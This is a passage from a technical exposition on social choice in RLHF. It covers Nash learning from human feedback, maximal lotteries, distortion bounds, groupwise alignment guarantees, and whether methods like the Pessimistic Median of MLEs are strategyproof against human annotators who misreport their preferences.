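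The developer makes many of these decisions before training starts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a platform's contracting process may select the annotators, so some people with a stake in the policy never become parties. The developer also decides whose preferences to measure well. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where AI simulators label most comparisons on people's behalf, and some people's preferences are harder to simulate than others'. Its method allocates a limited number of human labels where they add most to a welfare function, which depends partly on a priority set for each application. When the method favoured a designated group and poorly represented individuals, human labels on 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the average gap in predictive performance between training on AI labels alone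 and training on true labels. However, the welfare function defines utility as the accuracy of a person's labels, and accurate labels do not guarantee that the final policy will favour that person.

Another option is to avoid a collective decision. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) learns a range of preferences from a crowd's conflicting labels and adapts the system to each new user. Nobody has to weight the parties in advance, but the method does not settle what a shared model should do by default.

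## Nash learning from human feedback: choosing a lottery over responses

The methods so far turn comparisons into scores and then search for a policy that scores well. Nash learning from human feedback searches, without scores, for a policy whose responses people would choose at least half the time over those of any other policy. That policy may be a lottery, which gives different responses with fixed probabilities. Like pooled RLHF, the method does not require a record of who made each comparison.

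### What a single score does to a cycle

Without response D, Mara ranks the responses A, B, C, Nils ranks them B, C, A and Petra ranks them C, A, B. Majorities still form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No rewards can match these preferences, because they would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. Each response wins half of its comparisons, so the best-fitting rewards are all equal. With real data, sampling noise puts one response slightly ahead, and training with a weak KL penalty then moves most of the probability to that response.

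*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows how arbitrary the result of pooled RLHF can be. In its example, one type of person always prefers B to A, another always prefers A to C, and a third always prefers C to B. Each type chooses at random on the other two pairs, and the second and third types are equally common. Pooled RLHF without a KL penalty always produces A if the first type makes up slightly less than a third of the population, and always produces B if it makes up slightly more. The output of Nash learning changes gradually with the shares. When they are 30%, 35% and 35%, it produces A and B 35% of the time each and C 30% of the time.

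### A game between two policies

Imagine two players who each choose a policy. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and a randomly chosen annotator picks the better response. The chance that $\pi$ beats $\pi'$ is

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

and Nash learning looks for

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

If both players use $\pi^*$, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every opponent.

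In the example with Mara, Nils and Petra, each response loses to one of the others two thirds of the time. A policy that produces each response a third of the time wins half the time against any of them. Against A, for instance, its A ties, its B wins a third of the time and its C wins two thirds of the time.

Voting theorists already knew this solution as a maximal lottery. Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965 and Fishburn studied them independently in 1984, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015). In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved that the Nash objective produces a maximal lottery if indifference counts as half a win for each response. This condition holds if indifferent annotators choose at random, but developers should shuffle the order of the responses in case people tend to pick the one they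 see first.

If one response beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always produces it, even if each majority is only 51%. Nash learning is therefore not a form of distributional pluralism, which would give the other 49% the response they prefer 49% of the time. Such a response is probably rare, though, among all the texts a language model could write. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point instead to the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside the group by a majority. A maximal lottery produces only responses from this set.

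### Finding the equilibrium by self-play

A linear program can find the maximal lottery over a short list of responses, but a language model has far too many possible responses for that. Munos and colleagues therefore train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates how often people would choose the first. It can start as an ordinary language model prompted to pick the better answer, and then be trained on human comparisons. With enough data, its estimate for a pair does not depend on which other responses people compared, whereas a reward model's scores do.

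The policy then learns by playing against itself. In the version that Maura-Rivero and colleagues used, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is its average win rate against the others. But if the policy mostly produces A, C wins more often, and once C becomes common, B wins more often, so the policy can cycle through the three indefinitely. The average of all the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium, but using it requires storing them all.

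Munos and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a KL penalty from each player's payoff, equal to $\tau$ times the divergence of that player's policy from the base policy. The game then has exactly one equilibrium. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and the base policy produces both equally often. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy always produces A. With $\tau = 0.1$ it produces A 73% of the time, and with $\tau = 0.02$ more than 99% of the time.

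Their algorithm, Nash-MD, makes the current policy $\pi_t$ compete against a blend of itself and the base policy. With step size $h_t$, each round computes

$$\bar\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-h_t\tau}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{h_t\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\exp\big(h_t\,P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)\big).$$

The blend prevents the endless cycling, so the latest policy approaches the equilibrium and developers can discard the earlier ones. After $T$ rounds with suitable step sizes, the latest policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. For $\tau = 0.1$, this bound falls to 0.01 only after about 80,000 rounds. The proof assumes that each round updates every response's probability exactly, which training a language model can only approximate.

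### Tests with colours and summaries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared RLHF and self-play on Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B by asking it for its favourite colour. They simulated 2,048 comparisons for each population. In one population, two fifths ranked the colours red, green, blue and the rest ranked them blue, red, green. RLHF almost always answered red, the Borda winner, while self-play almost always answered blue, the majority's first choice. When green was removed, RLHF switched to blue and self-play still answered blue. In a population whose majority preferences formed a cycle, self-play gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF always gave the same one.

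This confirms the theory in a setting where everything is easy to compute. There were only three answers, and self-play took win rates directly from the data, so it did not depend on how well a preference model generalises. The researchers also filled a tenth of each training batch with the three colours in equal numbers, which kept any colour from disappearing.

Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on text summarisation, a more realistic task. They varied the share of the base policy in the opponent from none (pure self-play) to all. PaLM 2 Large, a bigger Google model, judged the summaries.

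| Share of base policy in opponent | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against base policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | **59.8%** | 98.2% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | **98.7%** |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 94.3% |

A little of the base policy improved the results, but a lot made them worse. The last row is odd because the policy trained only to beat the base policy did worst at that, when it should have done best. The researchers used the same settings for every Nash variant without tuning them, so some of the differences probably come from how well each one trained. They also warn that the comparison with RLHF is not fair, since the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality. The judge was a single language model, so the experiment cannot show how Nash learning handles people who disagree.

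### Irrelevant and duplicate responses

In the earlier example, moving D in two annotators' rankings changed the Borda winner from A to B. The move does not affect the maximal lottery, because a majority prefers each of the other responses to D both before and after it.

Exact duplicates do no harm either. If a copy of A is added to the cycle, A and its copy share A's third of the probability, and B and C keep theirs. But Halpern and colleagues note that a near-duplicate can alter the lottery however close it is to the original. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B, so that any mixture of the two is a maximal lottery. A rewording of A that 50.1% of annotators prefer to both A and B would get all the probability. With a KL penalty, such a small majority would barely move the policy.

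### Why comparisons do not reveal average utility

Following majorities can cost a lot of average utility, as it did in the college-admissions example. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much. They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The distortion of a method is

$$\sup\;\frac{\max_{\pi} U(\pi)}{U(\pi_{\text{method}})},$$

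where $U$ is average utility and the supremum covers all possible populations. A distortion of 3 means that the method always achieves at least a third of the best possible average.

Some loss is unavoidable, even with unlimited data. Let $\eta = 4.6$, so that a person picks their best response over their worst 99% of the time. Suppose 18.7% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. When A is compared with another response, the minority picks A 99% of the time and the majority picks it 39% of the time, which averages to 50%. Every other pair also splits evenly. The data therefore look the same whichever response has A's role, and no method can do better than guessing. A has an average utility of 0.187 and each other response has 0.081, so with many responses, A's average utility is about 2.3 times what guessing achieves.

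The loss arises because choice probabilities level off as the utility gap grows, so strong preferences have too little effect on the data. Increasing a person's utility gap from 0 to 0.1 raises the chance that they choose the response they prefer by 11 percentage points, but increasing it from 0.1 to 1 adds only 38 more.

Noisy choices are useful here because they reveal how strongly people prefer one response to another. The information about the Pell Grant lost 80% of comparisons because everyone always chose the response with the higher utility. With Bradley-Terry choices and $\eta = 1$, the mildly annoyed majority would pick the Pell Grant information 47.5% of the time and the others would pick it nearly always, so it would win 58% of comparisons. As $\eta$ grows, choices become less noisy and come to reveal only the order of people's preferences, so the unavoidable distortion grows.

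Gölz and colleagues proved that if each annotator gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many responses. This is 1.08 for $\eta = 1$, 2.34 for $\eta = 4.6$ and 5.0 for $\eta = 10$, so for large $\eta$ it is about $\eta/2$. More comparisons per annotator would not improve the bound for pooled RLHF or Nash learning, because neither method uses the fact that several answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues suggest that the time people take to choose might also show how strongly they feel.

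### Why Nash learning reaches the limit

The distortion of Nash learning equals this lower bound exactly, so no method can have a better worst case with one comparison per annotator. The proof is short. The chance of choosing a response rises by at most $\eta/4$ per unit of utility, the slope of the logistic curve at its steepest point. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, it rises by $\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12$. For any two responses, these facts give

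$$P(y \succ z) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,U(y) - \big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,U(z).$$

Now let $y$ come from the Nash policy and $z$ from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, so the left side is at least zero on average. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{U(\pi_{\text{best}})}{U(\pi_{\text{Nash}})} \;\le\; \frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12},$$

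which is the same formula as before.

The guarantee still holds with a KL penalty, but it then compares the Nash policy with the best policy that is no further from the base policy than the Nash policy is. A strong penalty can therefore still reduce utility a lot, and the distortion doesn't measure that loss.

Nash learning can also fail to find a compromise, despite its good worst case. In the earlier example, where two halves of a population have opposite favourites and B is the compromise, every pair of responses ties. Any lottery over them is therefore maximal, and with a KL penalty Nash learning keeps the base policy, as pooled RLHF does.

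### How RLHF can do much worse

Without a KL penalty, pooled RLHF always produces the Borda winner. Its distortion is at least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$, which is twice the distortion of Nash learning, and is at most the square of the Nash bound.

A KL penalty can make matters far worse. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three responses, for which these numbers work at $\eta = 5$:

| Response | Utility for 97% | Utility for 3% | Average utility | Win rate against C |
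|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | **0.194** | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | **3.6%** |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

Suppose C appears in the comparisons 200 times as often as A or B. The rewards of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often each beats C, and B does so slightly more often because a few people strongly prefer it. Suppose also that the base policy produces A and B equally often but almost never produces C. The KL penalty then keeps the policy from producing C but lets it move freely between A and B, so the choice depends on which of those two has the higher reward. RLHF selects B and gets less than a sixth of A's average utility. Nash learning selects A, which wins 71% of its direct comparisons with B.

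The loss grows exponentially with $\eta$, reaching a factor of 500 in a similar example with $\eta = 10$. If developers do not draw the two responses in each pair independently, the loss can be arbitrarily large for any $\eta$.

All this depends on people comparing responses very different from those the base policy produces. When people compare the base policy's own responses, Gölz and colleagues know only that the distortion is at least about $\eta$ and leave open whether it can be much worse. Their results are a good reason to collect comparisons of responses from the model being trained, but weaker evidence that existing RLHF models serve people badly.

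### Guarantees for overlapping groups

The guarantee for the whole population does not extend to each group within it. If 80% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 20% value A at 0 and B at 1, Nash learning always produces A. No single lottery has a higher average utility, but the minority's utility is 0.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that developers of a chatbot with user accounts often know something about each user and can give different people different lotteries. If users fall into groups that do not overlap, they can run Nash learning separately on each group. But a woman over sixty belongs to two groups, "women" and "over sixty", and can receive only one lottery. Treating every combination of memberships as a separate group would solve this, but ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most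 of them with little data.

Their method, GLHF, gives each group a lottery and a weight, then learns from one annotator at a time:

1. Mix the lotteries of the annotator's groups according to their weights.
2. Ask the annotator to compare a response drawn from this mixture with another one picked at random.
3. Move the lottery of each of the annotator's groups towards the winning response.
4. Raise a group's weight if its lottery favoured the winner over the loser more strongly than the mixture did, and lower it if the reverse is true.

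The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. With enough data, no fixed lottery can beat it by much in any group. The argument used for Nash learning then gives every group the same distortion bound, relative to the best single lottery for that group. A group whose members all share a favourite response does even better, with a distortion close to 1 if the KL limit allows that response. The error shrinks with more annotators per group and depends only slightly on the number of groups, but it grows with the number of candidate responses. The guarantee is therefore more useful for a short list of answers than for everything a language model might write.

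Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, simulating one comparison per person. They calculated distortion for six overlapping groups, using the ratings of people left out of training, and averaged the worst-served group's distortion over many runs. They repeated the test with six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", rated by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 playing sixteen personas.

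| Method | Worst group, coffee | Worst group, sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | **1.08** | **1.07** |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every response equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the worst-served group of coffee drinkers, choosing at random was better than Nash learning, which raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups. People in these tests always chose the response they rated higher, and the theory's guarantees don't apply in that case. With noisy choices at $\eta = 4$, GLHF still did better, with 1.09 against 1.27 for coffee. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a separate sample of the ratings, and they included groups with unusual tastes, so the advantage could be smaller for groups chosen without that information.

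GLHF improves on the single-lottery methods by treating users differently depending on their groups. This requires knowing each user's groups when the system is in use, and the method cannot help when everyone must share one policy.

### Lying to turn a lottery into a certain win

Suppose Mara's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.8 and 0. If everyone reports honestly, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third, and her expected utility is 0.6. If she lies only when comparing A with B, her reported ranking becomes B, A, C. She and Nils then both rank B first, so B beats both A and C. The maximal lottery always produces B, and Mara gets 0.8. If her last choice is worth 0 to her, she gains from this lie whenever her second choice is worth more than half as much as her first.

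If Nils and Petra also value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.8 and 0, Mara's lie leaves total utility at 1.8. But Petra, who ranks B last, drops from an expected 0.6 to 0. Nils can lie in the same way by moving C above B. If he and Mara both lie, C always wins and Mara gets 0. If all three lie, the cycle reverses and everyone again expects 0.6.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) says randomisation prevents some kinds of manipulation, but a maximal lottery can still be manipulated. Gibbard's theorem on lotteries implies that only random dictatorships are strategyproof here. A maximal lottery isn't a random dictatorship, because a response that two of three annotators rank first is certain to win, and the third annotator's favourite has no chance.

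The lottery does resist manipulation in one important case. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, consider sets of rankings in which some option beats every other by a majority. With an odd number of voters, choosing that option is strategyproof as long as no lie can produce rankings without a majority winner of this kind. They add that real elections usually have such a winner.

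However, a person can create a cycle by misreporting their ranking. Suppose Mara ranks the responses A, B, C and two others rank them C, B, A and B, A, C. B wins because a majority prefers it to each of the other responses. If Mara reports A, C, B, then C beats B, B beats A and A beats C, so each response gets a probability of one third. If A is worth 1 to her, B 0.2 and C 0, lying raises her expected utility from 0.2 to 0.4. A different rule for resolving cycles would not remove the problem. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch studied rules that let every option win for certain under some reports. They proved that only random dictatorships among these are strategyproof once the allowed combinations of rankings include some without a majority winner and are sufficiently connected by small changes.

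Whether Mara gains in these examples depends on how she compares lotteries. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, study people who prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better outcome, no matter how much better. Such a person would not care whether B was certain or all three responses were equally likely, since the lottery is as likely to improve on B as to do worse. Mara would then gain nothing from either lie. Under the same assumption, maximal lotteries also avoid Arrow's impossibility result. But with four or more options, even these people can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that always picks a majority winner when there is one. The assumption also leaves out Mara's reason for lying in the first example, that B is almost as good to her as A.

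The number of annotators matters more in practice. With 100 people of each of the three original types, one person like Mara who swaps A and B raises her expected utility only from 0.600 to 0.604. If 51 people of her type do it together, B always wins and each of them gets a utility of 0.8.

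## The Pessimistic Median of MLEs: a method built to discourage misreporting

All the methods described so far, except a special case of pooled RLHF, can reward an annotator for lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the source of the counterexamples to MaxMin-RLHF and the multi-party method, also shows that a fully strategyproof method can lose most of the achievable welfare in the worst case. It therefore proposes the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which is approximately strategyproof if the available policies satisfy a demanding condition.

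### How an annotator misreports

Suppose $k$ annotators each label $n$ comparisons that the developers chose in advance. Annotator $i$ has a true preference vector $\theta_i$ but may answer as if it were some other vector $\tilde\theta_i$. Her labels then follow the Bradley-Terry model for $\tilde\theta_i$, with $\eta = 1$. She cares only about the final policy's expected reward under $\theta_i$.

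The annotator commits to $\tilde\theta_i$ before answering and cannot flip particular labels afterwards. The researchers define lying this way because an honest annotator's labels contain random mistakes, and someone who corrected them later would be hard to distinguish from someone manipulating the result.

An annotator who takes more care can therefore count as misreporting. If two responses differ by 0.4 in reward, an honest annotator picks the better one 60% of the time. If she answers as if her vector were five times as long, she picks it 88% of the time. This counts as exaggeration in the model, but she may just have read the responses more closely.

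The model also leaves out some lies, because it allows an annotator to lie about political answers and be honest about recipes only if a single vector would produce both patterns. Strategyproofness concerns one person's lie at a time, so it doesn't protect against a group that agrees on what to report.

### What full strategyproofness costs

The main negative result is that, with $k$ annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the optimal welfare, however much data it has. With ten annotators, any such method could lose 90% of the optimal welfare.

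The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem with one prompt, where each candidate becomes a response. The feature vector of response $\ell$ has a 1 in position $\ell$ and zeros elsewhere, so a linear reward can give the responses any values, and every ranking is possible. Each voter becomes an annotator who values her favourite response at 1, her second choice at slightly less than 1 and the rest at almost 0, in the order she ranks them. A strategyproof RLHF method applied to these annotators is a strategyproof voting rule.

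If the method is deterministic, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem leaves two possibilities. Perhaps no more than two responses can ever win. Then the annotators might all agree that two other responses are the only good ones, and the method would lose nearly everything. Otherwise the method always follows one annotator, a dictator. Here is what can happen with five annotators:

| | Response $a$ | Response $b$ |
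|---|---|---|
| Dictator | **1** | 0.99 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | **1** |
| Total | 1 | **4.99** |

The dictator's tiny preference for $a$ costs the group about four fifths of the achievable total.

The proof for randomised policies uses Gibbard's theorem on lotteries. Each annotator has a personal favourite worth 1, and all of them share a second choice worth almost 1. The shared response therefore has a total utility of nearly $k$, compared with about 1 for each personal favourite, but a random dictatorship never picks it. Rules under which only two responses can win do not help either, because the proof includes many responses that could play the shared role, and such rules must give at least one of them little or no chance of winning.

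This second half of the proof has a gap. It assumes that a rule based on one person's ballot always picks that person's favourite. But one could also draw an annotator at random and toss a coin between her top two choices. That is strategyproof too, and it would pick the shared response half the time. For methods that use only rankings, a larger example closes the gap. Give each annotator 99 personal favourites, all worth nearly 1, and put the shared response in hundredth place. Under a strategyproof rule of this kind, a lower place cannot bring a better chance of winning, so the shared response wins at most 1% of the time. (A rule could favour that response by name, but it would then fail when the responses swapped roles.)

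Methods that respond to how strongly people hold their preferences are harder to rule out. The proof assigns one set of utilities to each ranking, but Gibbard's theorem requires that nobody gains by lying under any utilities that fit their ranking. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* notes that nobody has explicitly described all the strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected utility. The bound is therefore secure for deterministic policies but less certain for randomised ones.

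It is also a worst case, in which each person's favourite is worthless to everyone else and everyone likes some compromise almost as much as their own favourite. A group with more similar tastes would lose less.

### A median in place of a mean

Suppose responses differ in only one feature, and a policy can set that feature's average value $z$ anywhere from −1 to 1. Three annotators have $\theta = -1$, $0.2$ and $0.5$.

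| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility at $z = -1$ | 1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | **0.3** |
| Utility at $z = 1$ | −1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

A utilitarian method uses the mean, which is −0.1, so it sets $z = -1$. If annotator 3 reports 2 instead of 0.5, the mean rises to 0.4 and the method sets $z = 1$. Her utility rises from −0.5 to 0.5.

She cannot do this to the median, which stays at 0.2 whether she reports 0.5, 2 or 200. Reporting less than 0.2 would only lower it, which she doesn't want. Annotator 1 is in the same position on the other side, since exaggerating his dislike changes nothing. Annotator 2 already gets the policy she prefers.

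However, the median is positive, so the method sets $z = 1$, and total utility is −0.3 instead of 0.3. With an odd number of annotators, the median has whichever sign most of them have, so using its sign is the same as taking a majority vote on whether the feature should be high or low. A majority vote ignores how strongly people feel, so annotators gain nothing by exaggerating, but the method also ignores that annotator 1 cares more than the other two combined.

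Comparing the median with the mean of honest reports is a little unfair, because the mean gives people a reason to misreport. Suppose the method limits reports to the range from −1 to 1 and everyone exaggerates as far as possible. The reports are then −1, 1 and 1, their mean is 1/3, and the utilitarian method also sets $z = 1$. The median does no worse here than the mean of these exaggerated reports. The loss from using the median falls on groups whose members would have reported honestly even under the mean.

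### The algorithm, line by line

A maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the preference vector that makes an annotator's observed choices most probable. The algorithm treats each annotator's comparisons as a separate dataset.

1. For each annotator, compute the estimate $\hat\theta_i$.
2. Put a confidence set $C_i$ around it:
$$C_i = \Big\{\theta : \sqrt{(\theta - \hat\theta_i)^\top \Sigma_i\,(\theta - \hat\theta_i)} \le \Gamma\Big\}, \qquad \Gamma \approx \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$
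Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error and, as in the multi-party method, $\Sigma_i$ records how much the features differed in that annotator's comparisons.
3. Pick one vector from each annotator's set and take their coordinate-wise median, which means the median of each feature's weight separately. Do this for every possible selection, and collect the results in a set $\mathscr{C}$.
4. Score each policy by its reward under the least favourable vector in $\mathscr{C}$.
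5. Return the policy with the highest score.

For example, the vectors $(2, -1)$, $(0.5, 3)$ and $(-1, 0.4)$ have the coordinate-wise median $(0.5, 0.4)$, which is not one of the three vectors. Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 closely resemble those in the utilitarian version of the multi-party method, but step 3 uses the median instead of the sum.

### Why the available policies must fill a box

The coordinate-wise median is computed separately for each feature, which protects against lying only if a policy can also set each feature separately. The researchers therefore assume that the average features of the available policies fill a box. If every feature runs from −1 to 1, there must be a policy for each combination of values in that range, including those where every feature is at −1 or 1.

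Under this assumption, and with the preference vectors known exactly, the best policy for the median vector sets each feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative. An annotator's utility is a sum with one term per feature, and her report about one feature does not affect the others. Each feature is in effect decided by a separate majority vote between 1 and −1, and she does best by voting for the value she prefers, so the method is exactly strategyproof.

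The elections in the impossibility proof do not satisfy the assumption. Each response there has its own feature, so a policy's average features are the probabilities with which it gives each response. These must add up to 1. With three responses, their possible values form a triangle instead of a box, because a box would require a policy that gave all three responses with certainty.

A single annotator can manipulate the median on the triangle. The numbers below are each annotator's utilities, and the method picks the response with the highest median.

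| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Median, honest reports | 0.2 | 0.5 | **0.6** |
| Median if annotator 1 reports 0.9 for B | 0.2 | **0.9** | 0.6 |

Annotator 1 exaggerates how much he likes B, which prevents C from winning and gains him 0.5. He could not do this in a box, because raising B's feature would not lower C's.

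The policies' average features can form a box if each prompt's responses differ in only one feature. Suppose half the prompts have responses that differ only in brevity, with features $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, and the other half have responses that differ only in warmth, with features $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$. Averaged over all prompts, the policies' features fill the square from −1 to 1 in both brevity and warmth.

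For a real language model, the assumption looks hard to satisfy. Features often constrain each other: an answer cannot be both as short and as detailed as possible. The box must also line up with the chosen features, and a model's internal features have no natural axes. Rotating them would leave every annotator's preferences unchanged but could change the median. A penalty for moving away from the base policy would tend to cut off the corners of the box, and the researchers leave restricted sets of policies to future work. (The section on random dictatorship describes strategyproof votes on individual queries, which need no box.)

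Even in a perfect box, two annotators can gain by trading votes. Suppose three annotators have these preferences over two features:

| | Preference vector | Utility, honest reports | Utility after the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | $(3, -1)$ | −2 | **2** |
| Annotator 2 | $(-1, 3)$ | −2 | **2** |
| Annotator 3 | $(-1, -1)$ | **2** | −2 |

Honest reports give the median $(-1,-1)$, so the policy sets both features to −1. If annotators 1 and 2 agree to report that they like both features, the policy sets both to 1. Each accepts a loss on the feature they care less about to win on the one they care about more. Total utility rises from −2 to 2, so the trade recovers some of the information about intensity that majority voting discards. But annotator 1 has an incentive to break the deal, because reporting honestly while annotator 2 keeps to it gives annotator 1 a utility of 4.

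### How noise brings back an incentive to exaggerate

In practice, the method has to estimate everyone's preferences from noisy labels. Suppose its estimates for the three earlier annotators, $\theta = -1$, $0.2$ and $0.5$, are correct, but each has a margin of 0.3 on either side.

The possible medians now run from −0.1 to 0.5, so it is unclear whether the majority likes the feature. The worst case is −0.1 at $z = 1$, −0.5 at $z = -1$, and 0 at $z = 0$, so the method chooses $z = 0$. Annotator 2 prefers $z = 1$, and she can get it by answering as if her weight were 1. The possible medians then run from 0.2 to 0.8, all positive, and her utility rises from 0 to 0.2.

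The researchers argue that this kind of exaggeration cannot increase the welfare loss, because it protects people's true signs from estimation errors. In this example, though, total utility falls from 0 to −0.3, because the exaggeration protects the majority's sign and the majority's choice has lower total utility.

The cautious choice of $z = 0$ also depends on where zero falls on the feature's scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every response's feature would make the range 0 to 2 without affecting any comparison. The method would still choose 0, but that would now be the low end of the range, the option annotators 2 and 3 like least.

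### The bound on what an annotator can gain

With one feature, a short argument shows why an annotator can gain only a little by lying. If the margin of error is $r$, the estimate is normally within $r$ of her true weight, and every value in her confidence set is within $2r$ of it. If her true weight is larger than $2r$, the whole set already has the correct sign, so exaggerating gains her nothing. If it is smaller, she cares little about the feature, and moving $z$ from one end of the range to the other would gain her at most twice her weight, which is no more than $4r$.

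The theorem for $d$ features states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{gain from misreporting} \;\le\; c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i = \max_\pi \sqrt{\bar\varphi_\pi^\top\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,\bar\varphi_\pi},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\bar\varphi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of policy $\pi$. Four times as many comparisons per annotator cut the bound roughly in half.

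The coverage term $\kappa_i$ is large if annotator $i$'s comparisons give little information about even one policy. Suppose her comparisons give as little information about warmth as those in the multi-party example, and both features run from 0 to 1. The expression being maximized is 1 for a policy that is brief but not warm and about 10 for one that is both, so $\kappa_i$ is about 10 even if the first policy is the best one.

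Guarantees for offline RLHF, where the data are fixed in advance, usually depend only on how well the data cover the optimal policy. Strategyproofness requires broader coverage because it must hold whatever the other annotators report, and their reports, true or false, could lead the method to any policy in the box. If the developers only want honesty to be an equilibrium, so that nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest, the data need only cover the policy that honest reports produce. An annotator's answers cannot weaken the guarantee, since $\Sigma_i$ depends only on which responses she compared.

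One step in the preprint's proof is doubtful. It treats the learned policy as the best one for the worst case in annotator $i$'s own confidence set, but the algorithm chose it for the worst-case median. These policies can differ when there are several features whose estimation errors are related. The one-feature argument above does not depend on this step, but the general bound needs a more careful proof.

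### The bound on lost welfare

If all annotators are honest, a second theorem bounds the loss of average utility relative to the best policy, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c\,k\,C^*\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C^*$ measures how well the annotators' comparisons cover the optimal policy, taking the annotator with the worst coverage. The left-hand term is supposed to cover the difference between the median and the mean, and the right-hand term covers estimation error. The researchers give the same bound for annotators who follow any weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is never worse than an alternative whatever the others do. That result relies on the argument that exaggeration is harmless.

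The right-hand term is small only when $n$ is much larger than $k^2 d$. With 100 annotators and 10 features, each annotator would have to make far more than 100,000 comparisons.

The factor $k$ in that term seems to come from the proof technique. The researchers replace the annotators' true vectors with estimates one at a time and add up the errors, which produces the same factor even when the annotators have identical preferences. But a median cannot move further than the largest single error in its inputs. Applying this bound to each feature separately would replace $k$ with a factor that depends on the number of features and the coverage of the data.

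The constant $c$ also matters, since in the proof it grows with $2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}$, where $R$ is the largest reward a response can have. This expression is about 5 for $R = 1$ and 150 for $R = 5$. It grows because the exact size of a large reward difference is hard to estimate from choices.

The researchers extend the method to tasks with several steps, in which annotators compare whole sequences of actions. The bounds keep the same form, but $R$ becomes the total reward over all the steps. For ten steps with rewards of up to 1 each, the factor is about 22,000.

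The preprint contains no experiments or simulations, so it gives no evidence that the method would beat the simpler ones on realistic amounts of data.

### Does the method converge to the optimum?

The researchers conclude that the method approaches the optimal policy as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. This is false for many populations. Suppose there is one feature, and 40% of people have $\theta = -1$ while 60% have $\theta = 0.2$. The mean is −0.28, so the best policy sets $z = -1$ and gives an average utility of 0.28. The median is 0.2, so the method sets $z = 1$ and gives an average utility of −0.28.

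Adding annotators makes the wrong choice more likely. In a random sample of 11 people, the 60% group has a majority about 75% of the time, and the method then chooses wrongly if its estimates are accurate. With 101 people, this happens about 98% of the time. The example meets the box assumption, and the problem remains however much data the developers have on every policy.

The mistake is in the lemma that the sample median gets arbitrarily close to the sample mean as the number of annotators grows. The lemma assumes only that the distribution of preferences is sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are rare, which is true of every bounded distribution. The proof uses the fact that the median can exceed the mean by some amount $t$ only if at least half of the sampled people do, and treats that as very unlikely. But in the example, with $t = 0.3$, 60% of the population exceeds the mean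 by that much.

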